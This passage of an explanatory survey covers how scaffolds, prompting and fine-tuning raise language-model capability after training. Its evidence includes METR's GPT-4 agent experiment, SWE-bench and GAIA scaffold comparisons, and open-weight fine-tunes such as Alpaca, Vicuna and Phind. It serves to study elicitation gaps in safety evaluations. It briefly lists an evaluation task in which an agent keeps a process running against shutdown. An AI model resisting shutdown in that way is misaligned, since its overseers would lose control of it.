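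The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the choice of data. The figure of 9 comes from PaLM, whose largest version Google had trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher without the prompt, so the prompt looked more valuable than it was. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic and got gains of 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the result meaningless. The new tests also involved less mathematics, so undertraining may not account for the whole difference.

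Two of the comparisons, including the one for Toolformer, are between models from different families, so the measured gains include the effects of any differences in architecture or training data.

Some agents do tasks that a language model of any size can't do without a scaffold, the software built around it. One used GPT-4 connected to laboratory hardware to plan and carry out chemical syntheses, and another played Minecraft. C′ doesn't exist for many such agents, so Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for them and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead. The omission matters for safety because a test of the bare model would miss an ability that the model lacks entirely until someone adds a scaffold.

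The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the improved method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. A technique that helps larger models more will seem to improve from year to year as models grow, even if the technique itself hasn't changed.

The survey measured how much such techniques can add to a model, regardless of who applies them or when, so it also isn't a count of jumps after release. Google fine-tuned Minerva from a model that outsiders couldn't use, and OpenAI developed the verifier and InstructGPT using its own models.

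### A forecast built on the same unit

SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, wanted to know how fast these gains accumulate. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, people can keep adding new techniques to the model for years. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos added a few entries to the survey's list and tried to fit a trend to it.

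They first scaled each gain down to fit an imaginary average task. WebGPT, a GPT-3 fine-tuned to use a web browser, helped mainly with answering questions, so they turned a gain of 20 on such questions into 8 overall. They then discounted for overlap. Toolformer's gain of 7 counted only as 7^0.3, or about 1.8, because WebGPT already covered some of the same ground. Finally, they ordered the five categories from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and combined them:

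total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

The formula raises each gain to an exponent and multiplies the results. Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before, and the 0.6 is a judgement call. By late 2023, the running totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total gain of about 45,000-fold, compared with about 860 million-fold if the gains were simply multiplied.

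The resulting trend was a tenfold gain per year. Other values that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible in place of 0.6 gave gains from about fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, with good reason. To explain why gains must level off, they say that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps the gain on that task below 10,000. That cap is hard to reconcile with a formula that gives 45,000 for the average task. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also argues that enhancements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

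Their data also weaken the survey's estimate for LATS. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9% on HumanEval, up from 48.1% in OpenAI's test. Four papers had reported scores of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. GPT-3.5 with LATS does not beat the highest of these, so the comparison no longer supports the survey's lower bound of 10. The creators of LATS also told them that a running cost multiplier of about 168, twice the survey's figure, sounded right.

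Anthropic's informal estimate is lower, at a threefold efficiency gain per year from post-training enhancements, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Over two years that compounds to a ninefold gain, compared with a hundredfold gain for SaferAI's central figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers use forecasting exercises to justify their assumptions about this rate, but a forecast can't be much better than the data behind it. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the next step was to run experiments with the underlying model held fixed, and to forecast scores directly instead of compute-equivalent gains.

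### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published a similar experiment in March 2024. It advises evaluators to leave a safety margin for later enhancements and wanted an idea of how large it should be.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to solve programming puzzles, repair broken servers, copy a simple web game, fine-tune an image classifier, and keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. Two tasks were beginners' hacking exercises. Questions and reasoning problems made up about 61% of the weight, which METR concedes is too much. None of the tasks had been used to develop the agents.

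Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. The simplest scaffold gave the model a short explanation of its situation and let it run commands and Python code. A second version used OpenAI's chat format, and a third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a reward model chose one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

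With the simplest scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% (±2 points) of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 30% (±6). METR's own improvements together raised this to 38% (±6), but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are treated as independent, the gain is 8 points, ±about 8.5, which is compatible with both no improvement and an improvement of 16 points.

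METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once a developer has fine-tuned the model well. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than the simplest scaffold did, so an evaluator who used either one would have underestimated the model.

### Before release or after?

The rise from 5% to 30% is a poor example of a jump after release because it combines work done before the release with three months of changes after it. The 5% figure is for the base model, an earlier stage of GPT-4. OpenAI had already post-trained the version it first released, in March 2023, and METR's 30% figure is for the June update.

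Much of the capability was probably there before the scaffold was added. Even the simplest scaffold only works if the model writes its commands in the expected format, and the March version could already follow instructions of that kind. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions and found that the March version was typically good at following instructions, including those about format, and that the June version had become worse at it.

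After the update, GPT-4 did better on some of their tests and worse on others. It improved on questions that require combining several facts. It answered these through an agent scaffold, which makes this result the closest to METR's tasks. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its accuracy at counting the "happy" numbers in a range, an exercise in repeated arithmetic, fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

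The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the June version mostly left out, so these falls are not evidence of lost mathematical ability. Its average answer to the prime-number question shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it labeled nearly every number composite. Half the numbers in the test were prime, so that alone produces a score of about 50%. In March, the same prompt had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. An update can therefore remove the benefit of a prompt that worked on the original release, and a different prompt might have recovered some of the loss.

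Only the step from 30% to 38% in METR's result came from outsiders improving a released model, and they had computing credits and technical support from OpenAI.

### Why the two studies are compatible

The studies' results seem closer when expressed in the same unit. METR reports that OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by about as much as switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. On that assumption, OpenAI's post-training had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, well within the survey's usual range. METR's own work added 8 points, compared with 26 for OpenAI's, which converts to a gain of 10^(8/26), or about 2. Neither group did this calculation, and it rests on guesses about how OpenAI trained its models, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

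Much of the difference therefore comes from the baseline. Several of the survey's largest gains were measured from a model with little or no fine-tuning for the task, and METR's 5% figure also came from such a model. METR applied its own techniques to a model that a well-funded company had already spent months improving.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of tasks. In the survey, a verifier for mathematics was tested on mathematics and a web browser on questions whose answers are on the web, while METR needed one agent for tasks ranging from server repair to trivia. OpenAI's post-training, which greatly improved agents, added almost nothing on multiple-choice exams. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings supply the reward. Scores rose from 57.5% to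 67.5% on the quantitative section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on the SAT's mathematics section. A multiple-choice question requires only a one-letter answer, which a base model can give without having learned to act on instructions.

The survey and METR also selected their results differently. The survey collected techniques that had worked well enough to be published, whereas METR reported the results of its own set of techniques whether or not they were significant. METR also couldn't use some of the strongest published agents, such as LATS and similar designs, because they assume that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, and METR's tasks allowed only one submission. Many real tasks give feedback, so METR's results could miss gains that a user would get in practice.

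METR lists reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be at the right level for current agents, and it included some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, had succeeded on at least one of their tasks. This may exaggerate the differences between agents in that range. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so a better prompt might have raised the 5% and narrowed the first gap.

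METR's reasons for suspecting an underestimate apply more to the 8 points. Dangerous tasks may be less similar to what OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave more room for easy improvements. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it never trained the agent on human demonstrations, an obvious thing to try. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* says that significantly better results seem likely, especially for someone with the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one has the weights and the most freedom to modify the model, so the experiment is least informative about what these people could achieve.

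Both studies also predate reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer over the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that users can often raise the performance of such models just by paying for more computation. METR's GPT-4 agents, by contrast, had stopped benefiting from extra tokens by 500,000 tokens.

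## 2023–2026: agent scaffolds on software and assistant tasks

METR's improvements added only about 8 points to its GPT-4 agent's score. Over the same period, other developers got far larger gains from GPT-4 on one narrow task, fixing bugs in real software. They measured those gains on SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 that provides much of the public evidence about scaffolds.

Each SWE-bench task starts from a resolved issue, a written report of a fault or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from just before the maintainers' fix, and has to edit the files. It never sees the tests that decide its score, which come from that fix. The agent has to pass two groups of tests. The first group failed before the fix and passed after it, so these tests show whether the issue is resolved. The second group passed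 both before and after, and these tests catch edits that break something else.

Hidden tests can unfairly reject a correct fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy", but the hidden test requires the function to raise a warning with a particular wording, which the maintainers had settled on in a discussion that the agent can't read.

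OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of them, which OpenAI concedes is probably too many. It published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. With a scaffold called Agentless, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. The model and scaffold were the same, so the doubling came entirely from the change of tasks. Part of it may be because Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks were impossible. Comparisons between scaffolds therefore need to use the same version of the benchmark.

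### GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite

SWE-bench Lite is another subset, designed to be easier than the full set. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard ranged from 2.7%, with an early retrieval-based scaffold, to 28.3%, with a scaffold called CodeR.

A retrieval scaffold searches the project for files that seem related to the issue, puts them in the prompt and has the model write a patch, which is a list of code changes. In the simplest version of this scaffold, the model can't open another file, run the program or correct a mistake. CodeR splits the work among several agents with different roles, following an explicit plan. With CodeR, the score rose by about 26 points, or more than tenfold.

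However, OpenAI doesn't give the dates of the GPT-4 versions behind the two scores, so some of the gain could come from an updated model. The method behind the low score gives the model almost nothing to work with, so the range mostly measures the difference between writing a patch blind and working as an agent. GPT-4 came out before the benchmark existed, as GPT-3 did with HumanEval, but a tester who used the retrieval scaffold in late 2023 would still have concluded that GPT-4 could barely repair software.

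OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its tests of autonomy under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities. It concluded that a risk assessment should consider what outsiders may add to a model, though it didn't suggest how large an allowance to make for this. It also concluded that evaluators should repeat their tests as often as needed, including after training.

### What the better scaffolds did

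A software project may contain thousands of files, so the first difficulty is finding the right one. SWE-agent gave models special commands for viewing and editing files. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) call this the first empirical demonstration that redesigning the interface can substantially raise SWE-bench scores without changing the model. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe several later designs in *Harness Engineering*. AutoCodeRover searches the program's structure instead of its plain text, and uses test results to narrow down where a fault lies. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and checking the repair.

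Small details of the tools matter too. Anthropic reported that models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so the editing tool in the scaffold it built in 2024 for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet required full paths. To change a file, the model had to supply the old text and the new text, and the tool made the replacement only if the old text occurred exactly once. Otherwise the model got an error message and could try again.

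In a typical run, the model looked through the project, wrote a short script that reproduced the fault, edited the code, and ran the script again to see if the fault was gone. This took 12 steps, but many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. A fix that passed the model's own script could still fail the hidden tests, which might check something different.

The most expensive addition is to produce several patches and pick one. The scaffold can't use the hidden tests to choose, so it has to rely on something else, such as the project's existing tests or a model's judgement. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes a system in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the patches and OpenAI's o1 combined the attempts. The system scored 65.4%, but because that result came from two models, it is only a rough guide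 to what a scaffold can add to one.

Sometimes a scaffold helps just by stopping the agent from discarding its work. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often committed their changes (saved them to the project's history) before submitting, so the grader received an empty patch. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. Those agents may have fixed the fault and still scored zero, which would be a clear example of an elicitation gap.

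### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 33%, 49% and 62%

The widest gap on SWE-bench Verified appears in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). Their simple scaffold gave the model a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with it. The best public scaffold they knew to be using the same model scored 62.2%, which is about 146 more repairs on the 500 tasks. CodeStory, the company behind the programming assistant Aide, built that scaffold.

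It's unclear whether both scores come from the same weights. Anthropic released an upgraded model in October 2024 and kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pimpale and colleagues compare the scores without giving a date for either model, and the AI Agent Index's *Aide* entry lists only "Sonnet 3.5" for CodeStory's record. If the 33% came from the older model and the 62.2% from the newer one, better weights would explain part of the gap.

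The October model has a firmer baseline, because Anthropic published a score of 49% for it with the two-tool scaffold described above. CodeStory's system beat that by 13 points. Anthropic had predicted that developers would quickly find better ways to use the model. If CodeStory was using the older and weaker model, its scaffold must have contributed even more.

Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, compared Anthropic's leaderboard entry with one from OpenHands, an open-source agent. Both used the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version dated 22 October 2024. At the end of December, about two months after the model's release, OpenHands ranked third and Anthropic's entry ranked ninth, so an outside scaffold had beaten the developer's own with identical weights.

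Pimpale and colleagues' 33% is 16 points below Anthropic's 49%, although both scaffolds offered little more than a shell and an editor. The gap might come from a different version of the model, or from Pimpale and colleagues' limit of 50 messages. Anthropic let the model continue until it stopped on its own or ran out of context, and many of its successful runs took far more than 50 turns. Part of the "simple scaffold" penalty may therefore be due to the message limit.

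### The gap narrows on SWE-bench

The benchmark's maintainers later wrote mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python with a loop, one tool for running commands, and a growing list of messages. In July 2025 the SWE-bench site reported that it had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, more than CodeStory's elaborate system had scored the year before. Much of the improvement must have come from newer models. Barbaste and colleagues find that mini-SWE-agent scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size, but they caution that developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different times.

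Comparing scaffolds on the same main model is a fairer test. Anthropic reported 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the custom scaffold it had used earlier, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026). Augment's system, which used the same model with help from o1, scored 65.4%. The 1.7-point difference is smaller than the chance error on a single score from 500 tasks, about two points. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found differences of up to 1.2 points between providers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with the scaffold unchanged. However, Augment's result was the company's first submission, so it may understate how much a richer scaffold could have added.

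Pimpale and colleagues used past scores to predict that the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with little elicitation, and 87% with the best public scaffolds. The 100-line scaffold passed 54% about six months early. Keenable lists 80.9% as Anthropic's own score for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.42% for its successor, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Simple scaffolds thus did much better than forecast, while the top scores were somewhat lower. The forecasts left out reasoning models, which may be the main reason the simple scaffolds caught up.

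### METR tests Claude Code and Codex

Developers now also sell scaffolds as products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, programming agents that each company has adapted to its own models. METR uses two general scaffolds of its own to measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. People regularly asked whether the commercial products would give higher results, so METR published a comparison in February 2026.

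It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

To judge whether the differences were real, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leans against Codex but is not statistically significant. These percentages measure how often one scaffold came out ahead, not the size of the difference. Claude Code or Codex could still have a modest advantage that the analysis did not detect.

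To give the products a fair chance, METR read the tasks on which they had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. METR also worried that Claude Code might be running out of tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

Some failures arose because Codex and Claude Code are mostly for interactive work, where a person would notice mistakes, and the test had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more work. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling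 the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate improvements.

METR also did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI makes specifically for Codex, which would likely have performed better. It used the ordinary version so that it could compare the scaffolds directly. METR doubts that the Codex version would more than double the time horizon, but missing even a doubling would be a large error for a safety evaluation.

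The choice between METR's scaffolds may matter as well. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. METR compared each product with whichever METR scaffold seemed to suit the model.

### Larger differences on other benchmarks

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests models with several scaffolds on each of its benchmarks and records accuracy and cost. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown et al., 2026) analyses HAL data for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tasks that include programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most of the comparisons are between one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and a specialist scaffold for the benchmark.

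They wanted to know whether the model or the scaffold accounts for more of the variation in scores. They began with a regression of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = benchmark + β × ln(cost),

where p is accuracy, the left side is the logarithm of the odds, and each benchmark has its own constant. This explained about 52% of the variation, after the usual adjustment for the number of terms. They then added a constant for every model, and separately a constant for every scaffold. The scaffolds improved the fit more than the models did. Benchmarks had to go in first because most of the scaffolds run on only one benchmark, and otherwise a scaffold used on an easy benchmark would have looked like a good scaffold.

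The result doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. The sample contains only frontier models, which are far more similar to each other than to GPT-3, and a wider range of models would explain more of the variation. Controlling for cost may also reduce the variation attributed to models, because stronger ones tend to be more expensive.

The differences in cost are easier to interpret. In some extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a saving that large equals roughly two years of progress. Other specialist scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens.

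The effects also varied from model to model. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own work made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. When one model beat another with one GAIA scaffold, it also did so with the other only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the ranking of the models stayed largely the same across scaffolds.

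Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance. They point out that all their results depend on the general scaffold they used as a baseline, and that specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The leaderboard also doesn't show how scaffolds improved over time. A large difference between two scaffolds means a tester who chose the worse one could have underestimated the model, but it isn't by itself a jump after release.

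### Three scaffolds on GAIA

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his hypotheses in advance and tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next. The questions require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model attempted every question three times with each scaffold.

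The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. The second split the work between a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using any tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Starace expected the scaffold to matter less for stronger models.

The table gives the percentage of attempts on the harder questions that were correct, excluding attempts that a software fault cut short. Most of its figures follow directly from Starace's counts.

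| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 76 | about 78 | 82 | 6 |

Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap. On the easier questions the pattern was closer to what Starace had expected, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

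The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points. The higher figure, which Starace regards as the corrected one, leaves out the attempts that the software fault ended, and counting them as wrong gives the lower figure. The fault ended 314 attempts across the whole experiment, all with Claude models and mostly with the two more structured scaffolds. It occurred when the software had trimmed web addresses from the earlier part of a conversation, which suggests that the missing attempts were longer than average and perhaps harder. If so, leaving them out makes the structured scaffolds look better than they are.

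The ReAct agent also had different tools, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor. Its low scores may therefore come from the browser as much as from the loop. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only about two points. But Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher without it.

Starace turned off every model's reasoning mode to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan first may partly replace the reasoning the model would normally do itself, so the differences could be smaller in ordinary use. The answers to these questions are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

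Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy. On the harder questions, the cost of each correct answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with the plan-then-execute scaffold, the most accurate combination, to $1.20 for Sonnet with the rater. ReAct made about 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to check whether a score is fragile, which seems worth the expense. Gundlach and colleagues go further and advise anyone measuring a model's maximum ability to try several scaffolds and take the best result.

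### Why did the gap narrow on SWE-bench?

Training probably explains much of this. Early scaffolds forced a model to look for the right file, reproduce the bug and check its fix. Anthropic noticed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. Guo and colleagues describe a wider trend of training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors on their own. Something similar had already happened with step-by-step prompting. METR's comparison supports this explanation, since it used other tasks and still found no clear benefit from the commercial scaffolds.

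Training alone doesn't fully explain this, though, because scaffolds still affect good models on some benchmarks. The GAIA results might be an artefact of switching off reasoning, but there are also large differences between scaffolds on HAL and between the two harnesses on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles discussed later. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train Claude to work well inside Claude Code. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, one of the HAL benchmarks, but METR found no such advantage.

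Saturation, in which scores near the top of the scale have little room left to rise, does not fully explain why Augment's scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 63.7% to 65.4%. CodeStory's improvement from 49% to 62.2% multiplied the odds of success by about 1.7, and the same multiplier would have taken Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 75%. A good scaffold therefore still had room to raise the score, though there was less room by the time Claude scored 80%.

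Faulty tasks lower the ceiling further. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no honest solution could pass any of those, the highest honest score would be around 84%, and scaffolds scoring near 80% would have very few tasks left to gain.

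But MindStudio's *From 80% to 93.9%* reports a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos. Either some of the faulty tests accept a correct solution that happens to take the right form, or the model remembered details it couldn't have worked out from the issue. OpenAI says contamination is increasing, and CodeStory conceded in 2024, in Aide's account of an earlier system, that models already had all the projects in their weights. A model that remembers a project has less need of a scaffold to help it search, so contamination could narrow the gap without any improvement in skill.

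Epoch AI rates the contamination risk for SWE-bench Verified as high and says that scores depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. It significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so comparing its scores from before and after that date is a poor way to measure how much the models improved.

The early gaps may also have been unusually wide because people built scaffolds specifically for SWE-bench. Pimpale and colleagues observe that the best ones often had separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Developers can now train this knowledge of how to repair Python projects directly into a model. In May 2025 the benchmark's maintainers released SWE-smith, a kit for training models to do this kind of work. After such training, a specialist scaffold adds little on SWE-bench, but a scaffold built by someone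 who knows the job could still make a large difference on a task that developers haven't trained models on so heavily.

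## 2023–2026: fine-tunes of open-weight models by outsiders

Unlike scaffolding, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Anyone who can download the weights can train the model on a task its developer neglected. They can do this on their own or rented machines, so the developer sees neither the data nor the result. Customers can sometimes fine-tune closed models too, as METR did with GPT-4, but only through a service whose limits the developer sets. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall the weights after release, so people can keep improving the model as long as anyone has a copy.

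### Three ways to train a downloaded model

The cheapest way is imitation. An outsider sends thousands of prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, saves its answers and trains the downloaded model to reproduce them. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to every token the teacher wrote. This rewards resemblance to the teacher's text and gives no extra credit for truth. A wrong date can cost the model no more than an unexpected adverb.

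Reasoning distillation uses the same calculation, but the saved text includes the long series of steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The downloaded model then learns from those steps as well as the answer.

Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher if a program can check the answers. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times and passes the tests twice. One method scores each attempt by taking its reward (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and subtracting the average reward of the other seven. Each success then scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure scores 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

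Practice tasks have to be hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough that it sometimes solves them. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes training a programming agent, mentions two collections of tasks that brought little improvement. The model often failed every attempt at a problem from these collections.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta's first LLaMA models, released in early 2023, were base models and followed instructions poorly. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 instructions and answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated nearly all of this data from 175 examples written by people. Generating the data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

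The five students on the team judged blind comparisons between Alpaca and its teacher model, text-davinci-003, on everyday requests such as writing emails. Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. This puts Alpaca close to text-davinci-003, but it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning improved LLaMA, because the team didn't report a score for the original model. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it answered Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

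LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published about two weeks later, does give a baseline. For around $300, the team trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site. GPT-4 then scored two models at a time, rating each model's answers to 80 questions out of ten. Against LLaMA, Vicuna got 694 points out of a possible 800 and LLaMA got 513. Against ChatGPT, Vicuna got 638 points and ChatGPT got 693. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, which was the basis for the claim of "90% ChatGPT quality" in the announcement's title.

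LMSYS attached an asterisk to that claim and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna's total score on the same 80 questions ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which other model's answers GPT-4 was comparing with Vicuna's. That 66-point range is larger than the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT, and more than a third of Vicuna's gain over LLaMA. GPT-4 was also poor at judging mathematics and code, where Vicuna was weak.

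Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers had gained ability or only sounded better. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and first had crowd workers compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

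On tests with known answers, however, training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations brought no improvement in general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and more data didn't help. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

The models had mostly learned to present answers the way ChatGPT did. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most imitation data and 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. One imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong.

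Imitating ChatGPT on one kind of task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions from 20% to 27%, closing well over half the gap to ChatGPT. Someone with a single purpose, good or bad, would train on one task anyway, so the poor result for broad imitation is only limited reassurance.

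Answer format may account for part of both the drop to 15% and the rise to 27%, so the model's knowledge may have changed less than the scores suggest. Natural Questions scores answers by exact match, so a conversational sentence can fail where a two-word answer passes. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch between chat training and the tests caused the falls.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. However, the paper tested only small models and simple imitation, not reinforcement learning.

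### Code Llama and a misleading comparison with GPT-4

Meta released Code Llama, a family of open-weight programming models, in August 2023. One day later, Phind, a company that makes a programming assistant, announced two versions it had fine-tuned on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions. *Beating GPT-4 on HumanEval with a fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B* (rushingcreek, 2023) reports that the general 34-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% on HumanEval before Phind's training and 67.6% after it. The score of a variant specialised in Python rose from 53.7% to 69.5%.

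This case meets the conditions for a jump after release unusually well because the weights were public, the baseline was available before the fine-tune, and the same test was used before and after. After fine-tuning, the general model solved about 31 more of HumanEval's 164 problems, far too many to attribute to chance.

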